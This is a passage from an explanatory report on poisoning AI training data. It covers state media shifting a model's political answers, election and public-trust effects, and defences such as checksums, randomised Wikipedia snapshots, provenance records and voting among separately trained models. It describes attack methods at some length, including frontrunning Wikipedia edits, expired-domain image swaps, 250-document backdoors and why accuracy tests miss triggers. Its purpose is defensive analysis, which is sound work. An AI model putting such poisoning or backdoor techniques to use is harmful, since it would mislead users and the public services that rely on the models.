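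The strongest evidence for an effect through training concerns China's domestic media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public training dataset with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found 3.1 million matching documents, which made up 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part and were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents mentioning certain leaders and political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official sites would have left most of them in the dataset.

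The researchers then gave Meta's Llama 2 further training on scripted articles, other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democratic country. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

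Commercial models showed a pattern consistent with this. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. Ordinary Chinese writing may explain part of that gap, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these models trained on.

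Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning but think the influence has so far been unintentional. China's propaganda officials wrote for Chinese readers, and developers collected the text because it was plentiful and free. The case therefore doesn't meet the definition of poisoning, but it shows that a state can shift a model's political answers through training. A state that wanted to do so deliberately could now copy the method.

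### Elections and official information

No one has documented a case of poisoned training data changing the result of an election. The audits graded what chatbots wrote and did not track what users believed or how they voted. Waight and colleagues cite many studies in which AI persuaded people, but those studies do not show that planted text reached voters through a chatbot and changed their minds.

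A planted claim has to pass several stages before it changes a vote:

votes changed = voters × share using chatbots for news × share who ask about the claim × share given a false answer × share who believe it × share who then vote differently

Take an electorate of 10 million. Riddle cites a survey in which about one in ten Americans got news from chatbots. Suppose that 5% of those people ask about the claim, 10% of them receive a false answer, 20% of those believe it and 10% of the believers change their vote. The result is

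10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 100 votes

All the rates except the first are invented, and a claim that dominated a campaign could mislead far more voters. The example shows only that a false-answer rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of voters are misled.

Wrong information about how to vote needs fewer steps to do damage. Suppose the 50,000 people who ask a question in the example ask about the registration deadline instead. If 10% receive a date that is too late, up to 5,000 could lose their vote without changing their political views. Greene and Shapiro, with partners at the University of Pennsylvania, tested AI models on eligibility and voting procedures for the 2026 US election. They report that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. They do not attribute this to poisoning, and a shortage of good Spanish-language material could produce the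 same result.

ISD points out that local voting rules vary between counties and change between elections, which makes them difficult for chatbots even without an attacker. It expects wrong answers to affect voters' confidence in elections, but that is a projection. An attacker could cause more wrong answers by publishing a false polling place for a county whose website is out of date.

### What governments gain from accusing others

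Several governments have warned about foreign manipulation of AI, and each has its own motives for doing so. France supports Ukraine, and the job of its agency Viginum is to find foreign interference. But Viginum's accusation against the Pravda network is specific enough to check. NewsGuard reports that the agency named TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as the network's administrator. This is good evidence about who runs the sites, but it does not show that they have changed any AI model.

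Romania, which borders Ukraine, warned in April 2025 that the network aims to manipulate language models. The warning appeared on the defence ministry's site InfoRadar (2025), which based it on the American Sunlight Project's report and included NewsGuard's ratings of the sites. Daly, writing for the Ukrainian state-backed outlet United24 Media, repeated NewsGuard's 33% figure and its description of AI tools as "infected". Ukraine is at war with Russia and benefits when other countries take Russian interference seriously. These warnings may be right, but they add no independent evidence because they rely on the work of the same two organisations.

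Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research directorate supported the project behind Hershkovitz's study, which recommends treating public datasets as part of the "national security attack surface". Agencies like these would probably gain money and authority from such a policy, which partly explains Israel's interest.

Russia makes the opposite complaint. In November 2023, President Putin said that Western search engines and generative models were biased and sometimes ignored Russian culture altogether. He also announced more support for Russian AI research. Waight and colleagues found that models learn from uneven collections of text, but a bias towards Western sources is not evidence of deliberate corruption. The complaint also helps to justify training models on material that the Russian state prefers.

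According to the OECD's incident monitor, China warned in April 2026 that data poisoning threatened political security and that foreign interference could make the threat worse. The monitor's summary names no foreign government, affected model or particular attack. The best-documented manipulation in China that spring was a domestic trade in chatbot recommendations. A foreign threat would give the authorities another reason to control what people publish online, and would draw attention away from the influence of China's own state media on AI models. The accusation could still be true, and outsiders could begin to judge it if China published the domains and companies involved, as France did with the Pravda network.

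## How attacks and AI failures affect citizens' trust in public services

Poisoned data can also harm people who never receive a wrong answer, by making them doubt the institutions they depend on. The Russian researcher Evgeny Pashentsev treats such doubt as a threat to "psychological security". The International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's report *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024), which Pashentsev coordinated, uses the term to mean protecting a population from negative psychological influences.

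In the Russian International Affairs Council's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, Pashentsev sorts threats from the malicious use of AI into three levels by how directly they target people's minds. The poisoning examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Pashentsev.

| Level | What happens | An example involving poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody spreads a distorted picture of AI, either frightening or too rosy | A false rumour that a benefits system runs on poisoned data |
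| 2 | Somebody attacks or misuses AI for another purpose, with psychological harm as a side effect | A fraudster corrupts payment records for money, and the public hears of it |
| 3 | Somebody uses AI mainly to influence minds | A state plants false claims for chatbots to repeat to voters |

Most poisoning of an agency's data would fall under Pashentsev's second level, which includes using AI to disrupt decisions or quietly alter them. But the level depends on the attacker's aim, and residents misled by a false savings limit in a housing guide can't tell whether it was a prank or a foreign operation. The scheme helps describe motives, but it does not predict how much trust an attack will destroy.

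*Personal Data Protection in Russia and the Risks of Malicious Use* (Pashentsev, Blekanov and Chernobrivchenko, 2023) describes an attack on the chatbot of Gosuslugi, Russia's online portal for public services, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. The attackers used the chatbot to spread falsehoods about whether the virus existed and to threaten vaccinated people with death. The paper does not suggest that they had poisoned the chatbot's training data, and it does not measure how the messages affected users' trust.

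The three levels rest on expert judgement. Pashentsev and colleagues call the method "anticipatory analysis" and say it can be applied to any AI technology, even one that nobody has yet misused. For an earlier report, *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Pashentsev (2021) questioned nineteen experts from ten countries. Experts can point out dangers that nobody has measured, but their opinions cannot establish how many citizens would lose trust, or for how long.

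Pashentsev's affiliations also matter. The 2023 paper lists him at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry, and the Russian International Affairs Council lists him at Saint Petersburg State University. The paper gives the Moscow metro's face-recognition payments as an example of a first-level threat. Fewer than 2% of Muscovites had signed up after a year and a half, and the paper partly blames human rights activists and opponents of technological progress for encouraging a negative attitude. By that reasoning, justified warnings about surveillance or poisoned data could count as threats to psychological security.

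### When one algorithm's failure counts against another

Controlled experiments provide firmer evidence, although they concern ordinary AI errors. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with a total of 3,724 participants. They preregistered every study, recording their predictions and methods before collecting the data.

Their first study used a real case from Arkansas. In 2016, the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled residents would receive. It cut the hours of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the rest read the same story with a person making it. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing this work in Kentucky would be to make a mistake. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm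 and 4.84 for the person.

When one AI system fails, people infer that others will fail too, and they generalize this way more than they do when a person fails. Longoni and colleagues named this algorithmic transference. The table gives results from eight of the studies. Each row compares two groups. One read about an algorithm's failure and then judged another algorithm, and the other read about a person's failure and then judged another person.

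| Judgement, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Algorithm | Person | Effect size, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to miscalculate disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Likely to miscalculate social security (national sample) | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Likely to make errors in fraud checks (technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Likely to miscalculate unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Reluctance to apply for disability benefits (national sample) | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.27 |
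| Reluctance to apply for family assistance (parents) | 3.97 | 2.93 | 0.55 |
| Reluctance to use a consumer protection agency | 4.36 | 3.56 | 0.52 |
| Trust in another police department | 2.52 | 4.02 | 1.13 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve and one person is chosen at random from each group, d = 0.35 means that the person who read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With d = 1.13, the person who read about a human failure would express more trust about 79% of the time. Most of the effects are therefore modest, but the effect on trust is large.

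### Why people treat AI systems as alike

Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans. People know from experience how much other people differ, so they infer little about one clerk from another's carelessness. They see AI systems as a group to which they do not belong, and they tend to think the members of such groups are much alike.

To test this, the researchers asked 502 participants how similar algorithms doing such work were to one another, or how similar people doing it were. The algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and the people 4.46. In a statistical analysis, this perception accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference in expected failure, or about 72%. The effect did not differ significantly between participants who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms and those who did badly.

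In a further experiment, the researchers made algorithms seem less alike by telling some participants that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. The expected likelihood of another algorithm failing fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person. This information should not have removed the gap if participants had simply disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard.

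Longoni and colleagues suggest that the public's inference may be unwarranted, because agencies develop their own systems or buy them from different companies. That is a reasonable objection when the fault is a programming mistake in one state's benefits calculator. It is weaker when the fault is poisoned data, because many services may share a dataset or a model. After one service turns out to be poisoned, the chance that another is affected is

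s × c + (1 − s) × b

where s is the chance that the second service shares the poisoned source, c is the chance that a service sharing the source has the fault, and b is the chance that an unrelated service has it. Suppose that s is 40%, c is 50% and b is 1%. The result is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01 ≈ 21%

If the services shared nothing, it would be 1%. So a citizen who becomes wary of other services after one is poisoned may be reasoning well. An agency can honestly reassure people that its system is different only if it has checked where its data and model came from.

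### What human oversight repairs

Human oversight also removed the effect. In a study with 304 participants, Longoni and colleagues told some participants about a Michigan algorithm that had miscalculated most disability benefits, then asked how likely an Ohio algorithm was to make an error. Participants rated the likelihood at 5.39 when the Ohio algorithm would decide alone, and at 4.30 when it would make only a first calculation and a person would decide. The second rating was not significantly different from the 4.60 given by participants who had read about a human failure and then judged another person.

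The participants were reacting to a promise of oversight and could not know whether the overseer would catch mistakes. At Mapbox, a human reviewer approved the antisemitic map label that the company's software had flagged. An official who checks a chatbot's answer against the same corrupted guide the chatbot used will confirm the error. An agency could therefore win back trust by announcing human oversight and still give people wrong decisions.

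### Applying for help and trusting the police

Three of the studies measured whether people would still apply for a service if they needed it. In the national sample, reading about an algorithm's failure made people 0.52 points more reluctant to apply for disability benefits than reading about a person's failure, though both groups were more willing than unwilling on average. Among parents asked about family assistance, the gap was 1.04 points, and those who had read about the algorithm were close to the midpoint of the scale. If people acted on these answers, some would go without money they were entitled to, and others would turn to services that cost the agency more.

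In the researchers' analysis, expecting another failure explained only 24% to 30% of this reluctance: 0.13 of the 0.52 points for disability benefits, 0.31 of the 1.04 for family assistance and 0.19 of the 0.80 for consumer protection. The rest may come from a dislike of having a machine judge one's case, regardless of failures elsewhere.

The studies can't separate these causes because every participant read about a failure. For example, if people who had read nothing would have rated their reluctance at 3.0 for an algorithm and 2.5 for a person, then the failures added only 0.15 and 0.13 points, and almost the whole gap existed beforehand. A comparison group that read about no failure would have shown how much of the gap the failures caused.

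The largest effect in the table comes from a study of 200 people that Longoni and colleagues describe as a test of trust in government. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had failed while helping the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island if that department used an algorithm or a person. The question covered only one department and one sensitive task, so someone who gave a low rating might still trust the state to issue a driving licence.

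The earlier research that Longoni and colleagues cite is mixed on whether people judge algorithms more harshly than humans. After seeing mistakes, people stop relying on an algorithm sooner than on a human adviser. But customers think less badly of a company when an algorithm causes harm than when an employee does, because they hold the algorithm less responsible. Citizens might similarly avoid a faulty benefits system without blaming the government for it.

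### Trust in the government as a whole

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a British experiment in which 1,198 people answered questions directly about the national government. Each person read short descriptions of how officials handle taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some versions, staff did the work. In others, AI did it and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. The remaining versions described the same benefits and added one of three risks: the government could no longer manage without AI, people could not properly challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

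After each description, participants rated, for example, whether the government always acts in citizens' best interests. Average trust was 3.21 out of 7 when staff did the work and 3.71 when AI brought benefits. When the description included any of the three risks, trust fell below the level for staff. The risks affected people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions even more strongly, raising it from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

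The descriptions presented risks, such as the difficulty of challenging a wrong decision, rather than actual failures, so a paragraph about what might go wrong was enough to lower trust. A poisoned benefits system could make two of these risks real, because claimants who cannot find out which records affected their case will struggle to challenge the decision. But the same result implies that a public warning about poisoning could lower trust even if nobody had touched the data. Pashentsev places this kind of harm at the first level, although here the warning might be accurate.

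The experiment measured immediate reactions. The median participant finished the survey in six and a half minutes, and no participant dealt with a real tax office. Wuttke and colleagues expect trust to rise while AI makes services more efficient and to fall later, as people learn about the risks. They projected that sequence rather than observing it, because different participants read the different descriptions at the same time.

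*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an online experiment in Belgium in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust. People's existing trust in government and their worries about privacy predicted their answers better. The British participants may have responded more strongly to what they read because it described specific risks. If specific bad news lowers trust and general reassurance does not restore it, agencies will lose trust more easily than they regain it.

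Trust also depends on the kind of service. The same review cites a 2020 Japanese study in which people trusted government chatbots more for simple, structured enquiries. A false answer about office opening hours might therefore surprise users more than one about a complicated benefit, although the false answer about the benefit would do more harm.

The Moscow report on BRICS countries reverses the usual argument by attributing distrust of AI to distrust of the governments and companies that direct it. It cites a 2023 poll in which only 8% of Americans expressed confidence in Congress. The Belgian result gives the idea some support. But the report also quotes a survey of 17 countries in which Finns trusted AI least, at 16%, even though Finland usually ranks among the countries with the most trust in government. Distrust of institutions may add to distrust of AI, but it cannot fully explain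 it.

### The hospital attack in Düsseldorf

Cyberattacks are closer to data poisoning in one respect, because the harm is deliberate. On the night of 9 September 2020, ransomware locked thirty servers at the university hospital in Düsseldorf. The hospital sent a 78-year-old patient who needed emergency surgery to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away, and the patient died soon afterwards. The attackers handed over the decryption key and disappeared after the police told them they had hit a hospital.

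Three weeks later, researchers surveyed 707 residents of North Rhine-Westphalia, the surrounding state. They asked which of several events had recently happened in Düsseldorf, including invented ones such as a fire at the city library, and counted people who chose the cyberattack as exposed to it. They then matched exposed and unexposed people with similar characteristics, which left 595 for the main analysis. All respondents also rated, from 1 to 6, how confident they were that the German government and its security agencies could prevent future cyberattacks.

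People who knew about the attack were 0.2 points less confident (uncertainty range 0.02 to 0.37). The researchers explain the drop through two emotions with opposite effects. Anger makes people want to correct an injustice and can rally them behind the authorities. Each additional point of anger was associated with 0.135 points more confidence. Dread, the expectation of terrible consequences, can make the authorities look helpless, and each additional point of it was associated with 0.370 points less confidence.

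The researchers conclude that dread outweighed anger. Point for point it did, but knowing about the attack raised anger by 0.493 points and dread by only 0.163. The effect of awareness through each emotion is therefore

anger: 0.493 × 0.135 ≈ +0.067

dread: 0.163 × (−0.370) ≈ −0.060

The effects of the two emotions nearly cancel out, so together they explain almost none of the 0.2-point drop. People may have concluded that a government that failed to protect one hospital would fail to protect others.

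The measure of dread also poorly reflects how people reacted to this attack, because its questions were about cyberspace in general, such as whether it is a deceptive environment. Someone who had distrusted the internet for years would score high without having heard of the attack. The researchers also could not randomly assign who heard the news, and they had no record of anyone's confidence before the attack. People who follow the news closely may already have had less confidence in the government.

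In 2022, *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, a summary on the website of IGCC, a University of California research institute, overstated this result. It reported a "precipitous and enduring reduction" in trust and deep anxiety among voters. The drop in trust was only a fifth of a point on a six-point scale, and a survey carried out in a single week cannot show that a change lasted. People who knew about the attack were also not significantly more anxious than those who didn't.

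### Distance and detail

*Trust at Risk* (2024) also analyses a survey of 707 Germans after the Düsseldorf attack, apparently the same people, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. Political trust was highest among those who lived near the hospital and lowest among those far away. The paper suggests that distant residents imagined something worse than what had happened because they hadn't experienced the effects directly. People in and around Düsseldorf may also have trusted politicians more than other residents of the state did before the attack.

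Among people who had heard of the attack, those who could answer further questions about it felt less dread, and their confidence seemed to suffer less as a result. Gomez and Shandler therefore advise political leaders to release more information after an attack, because people are calmer once they understand how limited it was. The evidence is thin. Only 15% of the people who knew about the attack, about 48 people in the matched sample, could answer all the questions. Calmer people may also have been more willing to read about the attack.

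The advice would be difficult to follow after training data had been poisoned. The hospital could say which servers the attackers had locked and when those servers were working again. But an agency that discovers false records in its training data may not know when they arrived or which decisions they changed, and its own officials may have lost confidence in the data. If the agency were fully open with the public, it would have to admit how much it didn't know, which could increase dread.

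A more basic obstacle to applying the Düsseldorf findings to poisoning is that the researchers limited their theory to attacks that disable or damage systems and have effects outside cyberspace. They expressly excluded mere data manipulation. A poisoned dosing model that injured patients might meet their definition, but a false savings limit in a housing guide would not, even if it cost hundreds of families their allowance.

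### Evidence that trust survives attacks

A larger set of experiments, by contrast, found no general loss of trust. *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, by Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti, tested whether attacks on critical infrastructure lower trust in government, with 607 participants in the United States, 594 in the United Kingdom and 627 in Israel. Shandler and Canetti had both contributed to the IGCC summary that claimed a lasting decline, so they had no obvious interest in contradicting it.

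The evidence from Matzkin and colleagues deserves at least as much weight as the Düsseldorf survey. An experiment can assign people to read about an attack or not, so its results don't depend on differences between people who follow the news and those who don't. Their study also had more than two and a half times as many participants, in three countries. But the survey followed a real attack, which people may take more seriously than one in an experiment.

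Even so, these experiments could have missed a small effect. With two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

If the researchers had divided each country's participants into two equal groups of about 300, the smallest effect they could reliably detect would have been about 0.23 standard deviations. For all 1,828 participants together, it would have been about 0.13. More groups would have made the experiments less sensitive. The experiments would almost certainly have detected a loss of trust as large as the one in the Rhode Island police study, but they could easily have missed a loss of 0.1 standard deviations.

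The two results may not conflict, because they concern different attitudes. The German survey measured confidence that the state could prevent cyberattacks, while the three-country experiments measured trust in government. Someone can doubt that the state will stop the next hacker and still trust it to pay pensions. Trust in government probably matters more for public services, since few people consider national cybersecurity when deciding whether to apply for a benefit.

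An average could also hide people's reactions if those with different earlier beliefs react in opposite ways. Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, questioned the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. Those who already considered cyberattacks threatening felt more threatened afterwards, while those who had considered them harmless became more convinced of that. If half of a population moved up by one point and the other half moved down by one, the average would not change.

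Dor and colleagues measured perceived threat, not trust, so it is an inference that trust would divide in the same way. In *How Cyberattacks Terrorize*, a laboratory experiment, participants who experienced a simulated attack were more likely to express a sense of threat, which the researchers linked to cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva. Fear and trust do not always change together, because frightened people could distrust the government or look to it for protection.

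Elections may be a special case, because losing candidates have a reason to encourage doubt. Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025), in *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, argue that unease about digital voting infrastructure has added to the distrust that polarisation and misinformation produce. They also argue that even an intrusion that changes no votes can do damage. By the same reasoning, a person might harm a public service just by claiming to have poisoned its data, since the agency could need months to disprove it.

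### The untested step

No known experiment has told citizens about poisoned public data and then measured their trust. The closest is *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), which studied software developers. The researchers first surveyed developers about how far they trusted AI coding tools, then observed professionals in a laboratory using a tool whose poisoned model suggested insecure code. The study can show whether people accept poisoned output when they don't know about the attack, but public trust depends on what people think after they learn of it.

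The argument that poisoning will erode trust in public services has been only partly tested. Laboratory work has shown that poisoned data can make a model give wrong answers. Longoni and colleagues showed that people generalise from one AI error to other AI systems, and Wuttke and colleagues showed that descriptions of risk can lower trust in government. The untested part is the inference that people would react to poisoning as they do to an ordinary error or a description of risk.

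The public may react more mildly to an attack than to a badly designed algorithm, because the agency can blame the attacker. In Düsseldorf, anger was associated with greater confidence in the authorities. If residents learned that an outsider had falsified a housing guide, some might side with the city that had relied on it.

People could also react worse to poisoned data than to a programming error. Engineers can find and correct a programming error, but an agency that has removed one set of false records may be unable to promise that there are no others. Residents may ask why a city let strangers edit a source that it used to answer questions about benefits. How people divided the blame would probably depend on whether the agency had taken reasonable precautions and how quickly it admitted the problem.

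Some loss of trust would do no harm. The woman with 8,000 pounds in savings missed her housing allowance because she believed the chatbot. If she had heard that its data was unreliable, she might have called an adviser and learned that she qualified. Losing trust does harm when people also turn away from services that work correctly, or stop seeking help altogether.

A fairly simple experiment could test the missing step. Researchers could divide participants at random into four groups, who would read about a benefits service with no failure, with an ordinary AI error, with poisoned data or with a clerk's mistake. The number of wrong decisions would be the same in all three failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, each would need

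2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392 people

or about 1,570 in total, fewer than took part in the three-country experiments. The researchers could ask about the affected service, an unrelated one and the government as a whole, and repeat the questions a few months later. They could also offer every participant correct advice from an unaffected service and record how many rejected it.

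## Preventing, detecting and removing poisoned data

An agency that finds a false record in its training data has to keep out others like it and decide what to do about the model it has already trained. Li and colleagues sort defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Some of the early defences need few resources and can stop a particular attack completely. Repairing a model that has already learned from poisoned data takes more resources, and it is harder to tell whether the repair has worked.

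### Checksums and harmless changes

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file. With a secure method such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different code, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same code. The maintainer of an image list computes a checksum for each picture and publishes it beside the web address. When a developer downloads the picture, the download program computes the code again and discards the file if the codes differ, as they would if an attacker had taken over an expired domain and served a false picture. Carlini and colleagues describe this as perfect protection against split-view poisoning.

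The same check also discards many harmless images. Websites compress, crop and resize their images, which changes the checksum even if a visitor sees no difference. Carlini and colleagues compared the images at one dataset's web addresses in 2018 and 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. A developer who required a match would have lost 62% of the surviving images, most of them probably harmless.

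Another kind of code, a perceptual hash, changes little when an image is only resized, so checking images with it would keep more of the unpoisoned ones. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

Checksums also protect only the people who check them. Two older collections of celebrity faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, included checksums, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each collection, they found only one per collection that checked them.

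A matching checksum shows that a file has not changed since the maintainer computed the checksum. If the picture was already false by then, its checksum will still match. A dishonest maintainer, or an intruder on the maintainer's server, could also replace both the list and its checksums. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of what maintainers release, which would make it harder to give different developers different versions unnoticed.

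### Changing when the copy is made

Frontrunning poisoning depends on predicting when a copying program will reach an article. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order. If the copying takes T hours and volunteers remove a bad edit after Δ hours, the chance that the copy misses the edit is

1 − Δ/T

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia took an average of 2.5 hours to remove vandalism. If the copying of the site were spread over 24 hours, the copy would leave out about 90% of such edits.

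The average is less reassuring for edits that are hard to recognise. An obscenity that lasts five minutes would end up in the copy about once in 290 attempts, while a plausible change to a drug dose that lasts twelve hours would end up there half the time. Attackers can choose articles that few people watch or languages with few moderators, and they can restore an edit after somebody removes it.

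The other proposal is to delay the release. Wikipedia would copy an article, wait, and then add any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. It would have to ignore other people's changes, because an attacker could use the wait to delete true sentences. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

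The main drawbacks are that the copy is older and the corrections take work to merge. A one-day delay would not have caught the false savings limit in the housing guide, which stayed up from Monday to Thursday. Neither proposal works for Common Crawl, because nobody reviews the whole web for bad edits.

### Records of where data came from

A provenance record lists a document's source, collection date and any later changes, but it can't show whether the document is true. The record for the false savings limit would have been accurate, with the correct address, a valid account and the right date.

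Provenance helps developers decide how much to rely on each source. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, because a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. Suppose 10,000 poisoned documents reach a filter and 250 are enough to create a backdoor. A filter that catches 95% lets 500 through. To let through fewer than 250, it has to catch more than 97.5%. The filters tested on false comments mostly removed pages for reasons unrelated to the comments. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments were also written as ordinary prose, so they are hard to filter out.

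A developer who records the source of each training document and the models trained on it can trace a poisoned document to those models and to everything else from the same account or site. Without the record, the developer has to search by content and may miss documents that express the same falsehood in other words.

Carlini and colleagues also consider accepting an image and its caption only if many websites carry the same pair, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. For text, however, the Pravda network publishes the same claims on about 150 domains, so simply counting websites would make those claims look well supported. A provenance record could help if it showed that the copies had a common origin.

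Relying on known publishers for training data leaves out much of what small organisations and individuals write. The loss would probably be greatest in languages with few large publishers.

### Voting among separately trained models

Some false records will get past all these checks, so researchers have tried to limit what each one can do during training. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. The models vote on every answer. A fixed calculation on each record's contents decides which part it joins, so adding a false record doesn't move the others. One added record can therefore affect only one model and change at most one vote on each answer.

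Suppose that 50 models vote on whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and "cat" wins by 35 votes to 15. Each vote that an attacker moves from "cat" to "dog" reduces the lead by two. After nine changed votes, "cat" still leads by 26 to 24. A tenth makes it 25 to 25, so the result depends on the rule for ties. In general, the answer is safe against

(a − b − t) / 2, rounded down

added or deleted records, where a is the number of votes for the winner and b the number for the runner-up. The value of t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. Here the formula gives 9.5, rounded down to nine, or exactly ten if ties go to "cat".

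Altering an existing record counts as two changes because the altered version may end up in a different part. Then one model loses the original record and another gains the false one. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four altered records.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on two standard image collections. The last column shows how many additions or deletions the method could withstand and still guarantee the right answer for at least half the test images.

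| Images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Adding models raises the highest possible guarantee but leaves each model with less data. About 50 handwritten digits were enough to train each of 1,200 models. Each of the 1,000 models for the photographs also had about 50 examples, but a single model was right only 23% of the time.

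### A guarantee against hundreds of documents

Souly and colleagues planted their simplest backdoor with 250 documents. Voting among models can guarantee safety against at most half as many changes as there are models, so a guarantee against 250 documents takes at least 500 models. With exactly 500, all of them have to agree.

For a large language model, that would mean dividing the pretraining text into 500 parts. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, so each part would have 520 million. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, less than half the size of the smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained.

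In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) avoided this problem by dividing only the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, each on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the group choose a particular wrong tool. The guarantee does not cover poison in the pretraining data, because all 500 copies inherit it.

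The group of model versions chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But on one graphics processor (GPU), an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the versions had to run one after another. Running them all at once would restore the speed but require hundreds of times as much hardware.

Guarantees for whole sentences are weaker, because changing one word affects every word after it. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models trained on human judgements of answers. With nine judgements changed, ordinary voting could guarantee the first token of only 10% to 46% of answers, depending on the model.

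Training many models does not necessarily take longer than training one, since each can be smaller. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained 16 small image classifiers in 2.9 hours, while one large classifier took 5.3 hours. Classifying 50,000 images took the group about six to eight times as long as the large classifier. For a popular service, this slowdown matters more than the training time, because training happens once and the service answers users every day.

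The formula is also very conservative, because it assumes that one false record is enough to change a model's vote, whereas Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 documents. If each of 50 models needed 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant about 12,500, assuming they were spread evenly across the models. Nobody has tested this for pretraining, but Ghitu and Wicker found that voting worked better in practice than its guarantee. They poisoned 10% of the human judgements to change what models said about certain companies, people and subjects. In the most vulnerable case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against a group of 20.

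*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaced the cautious assumption with a calculation of how many false labels each model could withstand. With this calculation, the guarantee on the small photographs was 26.5% higher for ten models than for 1,000. The calculation covers only false labels on otherwise accurate records, so it does not apply to false documents in a language model's training data. The main results also concern idealised, infinitely wide networks.

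No defence may be able to guarantee much more than voting already does. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn as much as possible from little data. This has not been proved, but if it is right, stronger guarantees will have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

### Why a good test score proves little

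A developer who receives a finished model usually starts with ordinary accuracy tests. These can show that the model has become worse in general, but a backdoor has no effect on a test that doesn't contain the trigger.

Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that 95% of models pass an accuracy test whether or not they have one. Out of 10,000 models, 95 backdoored models and 9,405 clean ones pass. The share of backdoored models among those that passed is

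95 / 9,500 = 1%

which is the same as before the test. The result would be no more informative if the test had a million questions, as long as none contained the trigger.

Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. The models in *Winter Soldier* have a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases. Testing them all at a million a second would take almost four years.

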